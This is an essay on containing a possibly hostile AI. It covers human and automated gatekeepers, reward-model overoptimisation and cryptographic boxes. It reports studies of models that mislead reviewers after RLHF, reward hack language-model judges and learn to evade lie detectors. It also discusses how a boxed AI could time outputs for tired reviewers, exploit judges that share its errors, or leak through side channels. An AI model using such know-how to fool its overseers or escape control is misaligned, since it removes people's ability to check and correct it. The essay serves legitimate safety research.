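Repeated contact might make people more careful. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also found that AI out-persuaded paid humans, including when it argued for falsehoods, but people complied less over repeated interactions after it proved unreliable. A gatekeeper would not get that warning from an AI that stayed truthful until the one answer that mattered.

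In none of these experiments does the AI search as hard as it could for persuasive replies. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will be most persuasive, much as a politician might choose among drafts from a team of speechwriters. This method becomes more effective as the AI's model of the reader improves.

### Approving what one cannot check

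A gatekeeper can follow every containment rule and still approve a bad molecule because the argument for it sounds convincing. The best-known experiment on this tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models this way and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training.

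On one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. On the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers tried two versions of the training for the passage task, one with a rater built for that task and one with a rater trained on general human preferences.

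| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, rater built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general rater | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate. They had learned to invent statistics and to argue more consistently for wrong answers, and their faulty programs were harder to read but passed all the tests that the students wrote. The reviewers spent as much time as before or slightly more, so they weren't being lazy.

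Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the automated raters for the passage task never saw the passage. The model saw so little of it that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, so it could have learned little except how to sound right. When they repaired the version with the general rater and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human study or the other two versions. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defends the set-up as realistic, because people with limited time can't check long documents either.

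The critics are probably right about ordinary training. A developer who can show the rater the facts should do so, and the original experiment provides little evidence about what happens then. But a laboratory that asks a boxed AI for something beyond human knowledge is in the same position as the rater who didn't have the passage. If nobody can check the answer, choosing answers by human approval favors those that sound right.

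Newer studies measure parts of the same problem. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80 per cent, while vague wording, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements all became more common on a shopping task. It did not measure whether anyone acted on the answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users who saw the AI's explanations accepted more of its answers, including wrong ones. The answers they accepted were least often wrong when they saw points for and against. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested a related change with people reporting illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, "evaluative" assistance raised the share who chose the correct legal provision by 28 percentage points compared with conventional explanations.

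The AIs in these studies made honest mistakes, but an AI that wanted its answer approved could deliberately choose weak points when writing the case against it. A second AI could argue the other side instead, though that arrangement has its own difficulties.

Reviewers also don't always act on the problems they notice. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in some of them. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own rating in only 21 per cent of cases with a planted error, compared with 17 per cent of cases without one. A gatekeeping procedure should therefore block an answer as soon as a reviewer expresses doubt, without waiting for her to reject it.

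### Many approvals

There is much less evidence about tiredness. The closest is from MagicSchool AI, a company that makes AI tools for schools, where automated evaluators flag suspect outputs for human analysts. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that only 0.6 per cent of the flags were right, or about 166 false alarms for every real problem, until they redesigned the evaluators and raised the figure to 49 per cent. The false alarms diverted analysts from real failures, but the study doesn't measure whether the analysts became less careful. Hackenburg and colleagues found no decline in their human persuaders over successive conversations, but arguing for money is more engaging than approving molecules.

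The average error rate would understate the risk from tired reviewers, because a boxed AI could time its dangerous outputs. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of dangerous outputs in the first hour of a shift and 50 per cent in the last. A test spread over the whole shift would give a figure in between, but an AI that could tell from the reviewer's replies that she was tired would wait for the last hour, when she misses half. Shorter shifts help, and so does delivering the AI's answers in random order and at random times, so that it can't choose who reads them or when.

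### Several reviewers

The obvious remedy is to use more reviewers. If three reviewers each independently accept one dangerous output in ten, and all three must approve, a dangerous output has a 0.1³, or one in a thousand, chance of getting through. But if each also wrongly rejects one good answer in ten, the three together will block 27 per cent of good answers. Requiring only a majority to approve makes both error rates 2.8 per cent.

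These figures hold only if the reviewers' errors are independent, but one persuasive text can fool all three. Suppose each reviewer still misses one dangerous output in ten, but one in twenty would fool anybody and the reviewers err independently on the rest. All three then approve about one dangerous output in twenty, which is fifty times the rate expected if all their errors were independent. Adding more reviewers can't bring the rate below one in twenty.

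The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that real reviewers share many of their errors. On the programming task, reviewers' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with each other. If the verdicts had only correctness in common, the correlation between two reviewers would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Reviewers probably shared errors because they checked programs in the same way, with two or three simple tests, so a program that passed one person's tests usually passed another's.

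Reviewers who work differently should share fewer errors. In the drug example, one chemist could read the AI's argument, a second could see only the structure, and a third could test the compound in cells without reading anything. They should give their verdicts before they talk, because a reviewer the AI has convinced may convince the others. These precautions protect less against an AI that chooses its text. If three reviewers each err independently on one random text in ten, an AI that can predict their verdicts needs to consider only about a thousand candidates to find one that fools them all. Yudkowsky listed games against a committee of gatekeepers among the variants he had no time to run. They would be worth running, this time with transcripts.

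### Adding channels

Adding reviewers also gives the AI more people to influence. Park and colleagues based an argument on this in their 2022 essay *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*. A boxed AI can influence researchers through any channel they use to study it, such as conversations, logs and interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside a model. The essay proposes weighing the expected scientific benefit of each bit of information a channel carries against its expected harm, mainly the added chance that a manipulated researcher helps the AI escape. By this measure, an automated test that reports one percentage is much better than having people read all the outputs. The essay concludes that, for a sufficiently capable model, a laboratory may do better to remove an interpretability tool or a researcher than to add one.

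*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) similarly recommended more caution with more intelligent AIs. Above some level of intelligence, operators should stop holding two-way conversations with an AI they don't trust, and above a higher level they should treat even log files and metrics with great care.

Closing channels also has a drawback, since a laboratory that looks at less of its AI's output is less likely to notice that the AI is dangerous. Park and colleagues treat this as a trade-off but admit that both sides are hard to estimate. They also admit that bits are a crude measure, because people judge the same information better when they have time to think. The result for the slowed AI in Hackenburg's experiments is consistent with that.

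The risk added by another reader depends on what she can do alone. Suppose each of ten researchers has a 1 per cent chance of falling under the AI's influence. If any one of them can release the AI, the chance of release is about 10 per cent. If release requires two of them, and the AI has to win over each separately, the chance is about 0.4 per cent. Park and colleagues recommend collective decisions and delays for this reason, although collective decisions offer less protection if a single text can sway several people at once.

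All of this assumes that an AI could persuade a researcher to help it, and the persuasion experiments only weakly support that assumption. Participants gave away part of a £1 bonus, or shifted their views somewhat on a policy question where they had no duty to hold any particular view. A trained guard has a written rule to follow, could lose their job for breaking it, and knows that the text comes from a system that may be trying to get out. Park and colleagues answer this objection with the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's LaMDA chatbot. He came to believe that it was "a sweet kid", made confidential information about it public, invited a lawyer to represent it and lost his job. LaMDA almost certainly did not plan this. But Lemoine is one of an unknown number of testers, most of whom presumably did nothing similar.

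The doubt about the experiments is well founded for a guard whose only instruction is to keep the box shut, because she can refuse without considering anything the AI writes. It is much weaker for the chemist, because her job is to let a good answer change her mind, and she can approve a dangerous molecule without breaking any rules.

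## Automated gatekeepers

If a laboratory fears that its chemist could be persuaded, it can let a program decide instead. Three kinds of program do this, and their errors have different causes.

A fixed test is a procedure, written in advance, that takes in only the output and returns a measurement or a pass or fail. A test for molecules might look for chemical groups known to cause harm, while a test for software runs the code on sample inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. A fixed test's errors come from whatever its authors left out. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) counts such errors in programming by showing a model only some of the tests and classifying its code as a hack if it passes those but fails the full set. Proof checkers are also fixed tests, though with much stronger guarantees.

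A learned scoring model, or reward model, takes in a question and an answer and returns one number. To build it, developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model until its scores predict the choices. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer i to answer j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))),

where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. The errors come from having too few comparisons, from the raters' own mistakes, which the model learns to reproduce, and from answers unlike any in the training data.

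A language model can also act as a judge. It reads instructions, the question and the answer, then returns a grade or verdict, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. It can apply a rule that nobody knows how to turn into a formula, such as "reject any recipe that a school laboratory could follow". It makes errors because its knowledge has gaps and because its input is text, so a change in wording can change the verdict even when the substance is the same.

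Many commercial filters are small judges of this sort. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes input filters, which see only the user's request, from output filters, which see the request and the answer. It notes that most filter models are far smaller than the models they guard, partly because a large filter would add delay and cost. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters.

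### Optimising against a learned scorer

The standard experiment on learned scorers comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Measuring how far a scorer departs from human opinion would take a huge number of human ratings, so a "gold" scoring model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

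They measured selection by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one, here in natural logarithms. When one keeps the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The best of 1,000 therefore has a d of about 2.4, and the best of 60,000 only about 3.2. With the original model's average score set to zero, the gold score followed the curve

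R(d) = d(α − βd).

The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at d = α/β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao's team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

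The proxy's score kept rising after the gold score began to fall, so an operator who saw only the proxy's score would have noticed nothing wrong. Larger proxies led to higher peaks in the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise would only slow the improvement, so it can't explain the decline. Either a more harmful kind of noise or another form of Goodhart's law caused it.

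### What later measurements confirm

The rise and fall also occurs in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate scoring model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fits these methods too.

The 2022 study left open how much selection a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took this up with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per question. In their theoretical model, the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, they prove that the average gain cannot exceed

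σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. As long as K is the smaller term, further selection can help. Once the logarithm is smaller, it can't, however one trains the scorer, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good. By this bound, a laboratory that wants to make good use of a search 500 times as wide needs roughly 500 times as many comparisons.

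Their experiments covered that range, from 600 comparisons to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, while growth in proportion to M accounted for only 57 per cent. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so it is clearer that the peak score grows slowly than exactly which curve it follows. The same pattern appeared when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels. They haven't tested this pattern with human preferences or by training a model against the proxy.

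The rise-then-fall curve is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same bonus to every answer, so all its scores are wrong but the best answer still gets the highest score. With other kinds of error, true quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

An experiment in the legal domain comes close to the case of immediate decline. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a model against a proxy score lowered its accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 test questions. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, accuracy had already dropped from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent at step 45 of 476, when the recorded KL divergence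 was still below 0.01. Only an extremely tight limit on divergence could have prevented this.

### When the gold judge is fooled

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran the experiment with language models as judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which graded answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to imitate its grades, then trained three other models to get high grades from those smaller judges.

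Some judges, with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, gave grades without reasoning first. Every model trained against them ended up severely reward hacking, earning high grades from its own judge but poor ones from the gold judge. Larger judges raised the peak in gold grades and delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. These findings support the 2022 result on this point.

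When the judges reasoned first, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold grades rose along with the training grades, but higher grades didn't always mean better answers. The researchers inspected over 100 examples from one model by hand and found that it had stopped doing the task and was producing text that misled the judge. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this pattern didn't help. The same model also beat the reference model in about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 is the judge.

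This result weakens the evidence from every experiment that relies on a gold scorer. A falling gold score is good evidence of a problem, but the score may rise only because the gold scorer is failing too. Somebody has to read a sample of the answers, and reading may not be enough to judge answers beyond human knowledge.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

An AI's honest errors are most dangerous when the judge would make the same ones. Suppose the AI and the judge each get 10 per cent of multiple-choice questions wrong, each question has three wrong options, and the judge accepts any answer that matches its own. If their errors are independent, the judge accepts about 3 per cent of the AI's wrong answers. If the judge has the same overall accuracy but is wrong on half of the questions the AI gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option on 60 per cent of that half, it accepts 30 per cent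 of the AI's wrong answers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

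A little of this agreement may not be error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, and it attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test.

Shared errors also affect how judges grade. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. They measured similarity by how much a judge and a model agreed, including on wrong answers, beyond what their accuracies would predict. The correlation between similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84. Better models tend to resemble good judges anyway, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and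 a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the Qwen model scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51 per cent.

Goel's team also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar errors. They stress that they have shown only a correlation, since nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it worse. Their tests used exam questions, where errors are unintentional. An AI with aims of its own can also predict a similar judge more easily, because its own reaction to a draft is a better guide to the verdict of a judge built much like it.

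Kim and colleagues report that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates more accurate ones, because it can't give credit for a right answer to a question that the judge itself gets wrong. A gatekeeper less capable than the boxed AI will therefore reject some of the best molecules, and the laboratory will be tempted to loosen the threshold.

### Panels of judges

Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, together they carry about as much information as

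n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the standard. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation no panel of any size could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1 per cent of items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, where independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Human annotators reached between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three test sets. That comparison flatters them somewhat, because the standard was itself a human majority.

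Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked panels to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
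| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges in the third row come from competing companies, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones brought in more independent information and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, though the panel of three was still more accurate on these pairs. On a second set, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0 for the panel of three. A laboratory that adds a second judge should therefore choose one whose errors differ from the first's, and the fact that two models come from different companies is poor evidence that their errors differ. A language model is probably better paired with a fixed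 test that measures something physical than with another language model.

### Training on the verdict

Suppose a gate accepts 95 per cent of safe answers and 5 per cent of dangerous ones. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that the answer is safe by 19. If the developers reward the AI whenever the gate accepts an answer, nearly everything will pass after enough training, either because the AI has stopped producing dangerous answers or because the remaining dangerous answers are ones the gate misses. In the second case, the gate might accept 95 per cent of both safe and dangerous answers, so an acceptance would not change the odds. The operators see the same high pass rate in both cases, so they need a separate test that was not used in training to find out which has happened.

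In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a detector that read a model's internal activity and flagged probable lies. They trained models on simulated preferences in which a truthful answer scored 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie scores 2 − 3t, so lying scores higher than honesty on average only when t is below one third. But this assumes that the lies stay the same. A model that finds lies the detector always misses scores 2 every time, so undetected lying remains the best strategy however high t was at the start.

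In some settings the training produced models that gave deceptive responses more than 85 per cent of the time, while in others it produced honest models. High detection rates helped keep models honest, as did a strong penalty for moving away from the original model. A training method that learns from a fixed set of answers, and so explores less, kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates. Training on a gatekeeper's verdict is therefore not always a mistake. However, these models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the factors that kept them honest all limited what they could discover. A more capable model may need less exploration to find the gaps in a gatekeeper's screening.

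The simplest precaution is to use one gate for training and another for the final decision. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge, serving as the second gate, caught the models trained with non-reasoning judges but not the model trained with a reasoning judge. That model also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, so the failure can't be explained just by the gold judge having taught the reasoning judge. The second gate also loses its independence if developers discard each model that fails it and retrain until one passes, because they are then selecting models by its verdict.

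Developers can also keep retraining the gate on fresh human feedback about the AI's latest answers. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### The case for automated gates

A program has several advantages over a human chemist as a gatekeeper. It doesn't tire, nobody can bribe it, and if the laboratory resets it after each verdict, earlier answers can't influence how it judges later ones. A single answer can still mislead a language model, but the laboratory can study that weakness on as many copies as it likes.

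The laboratory can also choose an automated gatekeeper's error rates before relying on it, but has no comparable way to set a chemist's. By moving the threshold of their lie detector, Cundy and Gleave could catch about 35 per cent of lies with almost no false alarms, or 99.8 per cent while wrongly flagging a quarter of truthful answers.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that go beyond their instructions, tests detectors on 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones, none of which its designers used in development. Because rogue runs rarely make up half of real runs, it also recalculates the results for a rate of 8.1 per cent. The rate strongly affects what share of a detector's alarms are correct. If a detector catches 90 per cent of rogue runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones, 95 per cent of its alarms are correct on the balanced test. At a rate of 8.1 per cent,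 about 61 per cent are correct, and at one in a thousand, fewer than 2 per cent.

A laboratory also has to set a monitor's threshold for its own kind of output. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that a language model used as a monitor could still tell hijacked agents from normal ones on an unfamiliar benchmark. Given one of each, it would rank the hijacked one as more suspicious about 93 per cent of the time. But a threshold chosen on one benchmark gave the wrong trade-off between false alarms and missed hijackings on another.

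Ball and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that there are models no efficient outside program can safely filter, so no testing programme can cover every possible AI. The proof doesn't show that any model now in use is one of them.

The more practical difficulty is that most tests measure a gate on answers that nobody has optimised against it. Liu's team gave a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge a list of criteria from the gold judge. Its agreement with the gold judge was 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, almost the same as the 89.3 of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge. These figures did not predict the results of training against each judge. Training against the first led to the familiar collapse in gold scores, while training against the second led to rising scores, at least one set of which came from deception.

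A laboratory can measure the gate's failure rate more realistically by training a separate, expendable model against a copy of the gate and having people examine what gets through. Liu's longest runs took about 120 hours on eight machines with eight processors each, which would cost little compared with a drug programme. The boxed AI never sees the verdicts, so the gate remains an independent test of its answers. But the boxed AI may be better than the expendable model at finding ways past the gate, and then the measured failure rate will be too low.

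## Sealing the computation with encryption

A gatekeeper inspects an answer only after the AI has produced it. Until then, the AI runs on a physical machine that gives off heat and radio waves and takes varying amounts of time to finish tasks. An AI that understood its hardware might use one of these side channels to affect the world before the gatekeeper had anything to read. In 2026, AI agents got out of companies' test environments in cruder ways, so a laboratory can't assume that ordinary isolation will hold.

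One remedy is to run the AI under fully homomorphic encryption, so that the computer handles only numbers that look random.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

With ordinary encryption, people have to decrypt data before they can work on it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. Whoever holds the key can then decrypt the result and get the same answer as if the computer had worked on the original numbers.

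A toy version needs only school arithmetic. Let the secret key be 1,009. To encrypt a digit, add a random multiple of 10 and then a random multiple of the key:

2 + 20 + (57 × 1,009) = 57,535

3 + 10 + (83 × 1,009) = 83,760

Decrypting a number means dividing it by the key, 1,009, and taking the last digit of the remainder. Someone without the key can add and multiply the two encrypted numbers without learning that the originals were 2 and 3. Adding them gives 141,295, which leaves a remainder of 35 and decrypts to 5. Multiplying them gives 4,819,131,600, which leaves a remainder of 286 and decrypts to 6.

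The random padding, or noise, grows with each operation. The remainders started at 22 and 13 and reached 286 after one multiplication. Multiplying by the encrypted 3 again would raise the noise to 3,718, which is larger than the key, and decryption would give 1 instead of the correct last digit, 8. Craig Gentry, who found the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009, solved this with a step called bootstrapping. The computer runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a fresh encryption of the same number with less noise. Bootstrapping is slow, and long computations must repeat it many times.

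If we replace the digits with bits, addition and multiplication are enough to build any program. The program can be encrypted too, because the computer runs a publicly known interpreter and the AI's code is part of the encrypted data it works on.

### Christiano's box

Paul Christiano, who at the time called himself a cryptographer and not an AI researcher, applied this to containment in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). For the laboratory that wants a molecule, his scheme would work like this:

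1. The laboratory encrypts the AI's code and the data about the protein, and keeps the secret key well away from the machine.
2. The machine runs the encrypted AI for a fixed time, and the AI writes an answer, which is also encrypted.
3. The laboratory destroys the AI.
4. The machine applies an automatic test to the encrypted answer. The result is a single bit, pass or fail, which is still encrypted.
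5. The laboratory decrypts that bit and nothing else.
6. If the answer failed, the laboratory discards it unread. If it passed, the laboratory decrypts it.

In Christiano's own, more ambitious example, people would ask the AI for the code of a "friendly" AI, one that would reliably act in humanity's interest. If the code passed the test, the machine would run it without decrypting it, and people would decrypt only the new AI's message.

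The testing computer handles an answer only in encrypted form, so the answer can't tamper with the computer. One reader suggested using an ordinary sandbox that wipes its memory afterwards, since simpler software is easier to check for bugs. That is a sensible defense against software escapes, but it doesn't address the heat and radio waves the computer gives off.

### What the encryption guarantees

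The security argument works by contradiction. If the encrypted AI had an effect on its surroundings that an observer with realistic computing power could detect, the observer could tell it apart from an encrypted harmless program. Secure encryption makes this impossible by definition, so the encrypted AI can have no such effect.

Another reader objected that the AI might send Morse code through the machine's timing by alternating pauses with long calculations. Christiano replied that an encrypted program has no way to pause. The machine carries out the same sequence of additions and multiplications whatever the hidden numbers are, and it keeps going even if the AI has given up. An observer can learn the program's size and running time, but the laboratory can fix both in advance.

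The guarantee doesn't cover influence through what people believe about the box. A commenter pointed out that the AI could create humanlike minds inside its computation and threaten to hurt them unless the operators released it. It wouldn't need to send the threat, because the operators could work out that it might make one. Christiano answered that an AI able to influence people without saying anything would be dangerous as soon as its code existed, boxed or not. He is mostly right, although the operators would find the supposed victims much harder to dismiss once the code was running.

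### Hard problems and hidden keys

The proof depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which nobody has proved. In current schemes, these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum attack that would have broken essentially all lattice-based fully homomorphic schemes, according to Schneier's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*. Eight days later, Chen reported an error in the attack. fprox's *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* describes another claimed result that would have threatened these schemes but also turned out to be wrong.

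AI may soon test these problems harder than people have. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is a good time for AI to get better at breaking codes because the world is just now choosing new ones, unless AI undermines all the hard problems at once. A boxed AI has a harder task than an outside codebreaker because it never sees the encrypted numbers that represent its own thoughts. But if the underlying problem turned out to be easy, the proof that the AI can't affect its surroundings would no longer apply.

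The second assumption is that the key stays isolated. Calculations that use the key also give off radiation, and a powerful AI might recover the key from sensor data the laboratory supplied. Christiano suggested doing those calculations on a quantum computer, or destroying the original key and keeping a restricted one that decrypts only answers that have passed. The restricted key would need cryptography that did not exist in 2010.

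It would also deal with a more ordinary weakness that a reader raised. Someone who holds the full key may decrypt an answer out of curiosity, even after seeing that it has failed. The chemist would then read the text that the scheme was meant to keep from her.

### The test as the weak point

In a comment under Christiano's post, Yudkowsky objected to the test rather than the encryption. The plan depends on a period when people can build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it designs is friendly, but can't yet build a friendly one directly. He thought such a period very unlikely. The proof methods he had in mind were meant to preserve the programmers' good intentions while an AI rewrote itself. Proving that a finished mind from a hostile designer is friendly would take considerably stronger methods.

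Christiano was not convinced, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The AI could be made to supply the proof along with the code, and people would need only a formal language for defining "friendly". He admitted that this might be as hard as the original problem. He wrote to another critic that the weak point was "the friendliness test, not the quarantine".

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about friendly AI, because nobody has written such a definition. His objection is weaker for narrower requests. Christiano noted that people could still use the box, in a very limited way, for a problem with one correct answer that a program can verify, since the AI then has no choice about which answer gets out. Formal tests of an output, such as proof checking, fit this description well.

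Many different molecules could pass the test, and Christiano accepted that problems with several solutions, though a more useful application of the box, let the AI influence people by choosing which solution to give. No program can certify that a new drug is safe in patients, either. Encryption does not shrink D∩A, the set of dangerous outputs that the test accepts, and an AI with its own aims can search for a member of that set as freely inside the encryption as outside it. Christiano's sequel, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, therefore turns to filtering the AI's messages, for example by extracting answers one bit at a time.

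### Secrecy without hard problems

Terrisse, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, has tried to remove the mathematical assumption by aiming for perfect secrecy. Perfectly secret encrypted data contains no information about the original, so even unlimited computing power can't break the encryption. In December 2023 Terrisse announced a plan to build such a box from a quantum encryption scheme by Min Liang, which was supposed to be both fast and perfectly secret.

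About four months later, *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* reported that Liang's scheme leaks information. One basic quantum operation flips a target bit only if a control bit is 1. In Liang's scheme, the encrypted data stayed the same when the control bit was 0, so anyone running the program could learn that bit by checking whether the data changed. Terrisse's repair works only for a limited family of operations, which aren't enough to build every program.

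Earlier theory gave good reason to expect difficulties. *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (2014) had proved that with perfect secrecy, the resources needed for deterministic, fully homomorphic encryption grow exponentially, even with quantum computers. *Limitations on Transversal Computation through Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (2017) adds that allowing slightly imperfect secrecy doesn't avoid this growth. It also identifies a way around the result, which is to let the parties exchange messages during the computation.

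Terrisse's post of 19 July 2026, *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, takes that route. It uses secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s that splits each secret among several machines. Suppose the secret is 5. The laboratory draws a line that has height 5 at zero and a random slope, say 2, and gives three machines its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 9 and 11. One point fits lines through every possible starting height, so no machine can work out the secret alone, while any two can. (Real systems use a finite set of numbers, in which a slope can be truly random.)

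If a second secret, 7, is the start of a line with slope 4, the machines hold 11, 15 and 19. Each machine adds its two numbers, giving 18, 24 and 30. These lie on a line that starts at 12, the sum of the secrets. Multiplication is harder because multiplying two lines gives a curve. The machines have to exchange disguised numbers to get back to a line, so each layer of multiplications needs a round of communication.

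The mathematics is sound and well established, but the title overstates the result. The proof assumes that all three machines follow the protocol and that nothing leaks between them. It shows that each machine's numbers are random when taken alone, but it doesn't rule out an effect that depends on two machines together, such as one sensor picking up radio emissions from both. The scheme therefore brings back the need for physical isolation, which Christiano's box was meant to reduce. Terrisse recommends keeping the machines at least a kilometre apart, underground and in metal cages, and concedes that leaks may still occur. Researchers have confirmed covert signals at distances of up to 87.5 metres.

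The post also reports a demonstration on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. Each step took about a second, three times as long as without the protocol. But the program kept all three machines' shares on one computer, so this time doesn't include the delay between distant machines. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so if the machines were that far apart, signal delays alone would add nearly an hour to a computation with a billion successive layers of multiplication.

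Terrisse doesn't say how to test the output. The three machines could run the test on their shares and reveal only whether the output passed, as in Christiano's scheme, but that wouldn't make the test any better.

### The cost in time

In 2010 Christiano guessed that an encrypted program might run a couple of billion times slower on dedicated hardware, and that concerted work might reduce the slowdown to a hundred times. More recent estimates range from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. *The Pragmatic Side of Cryptographically Boxing AI* explains that the range is wide because efficiency varies between implementations. An hour of ordinary computation would take about six weeks at the low end and 114 years at the high end.

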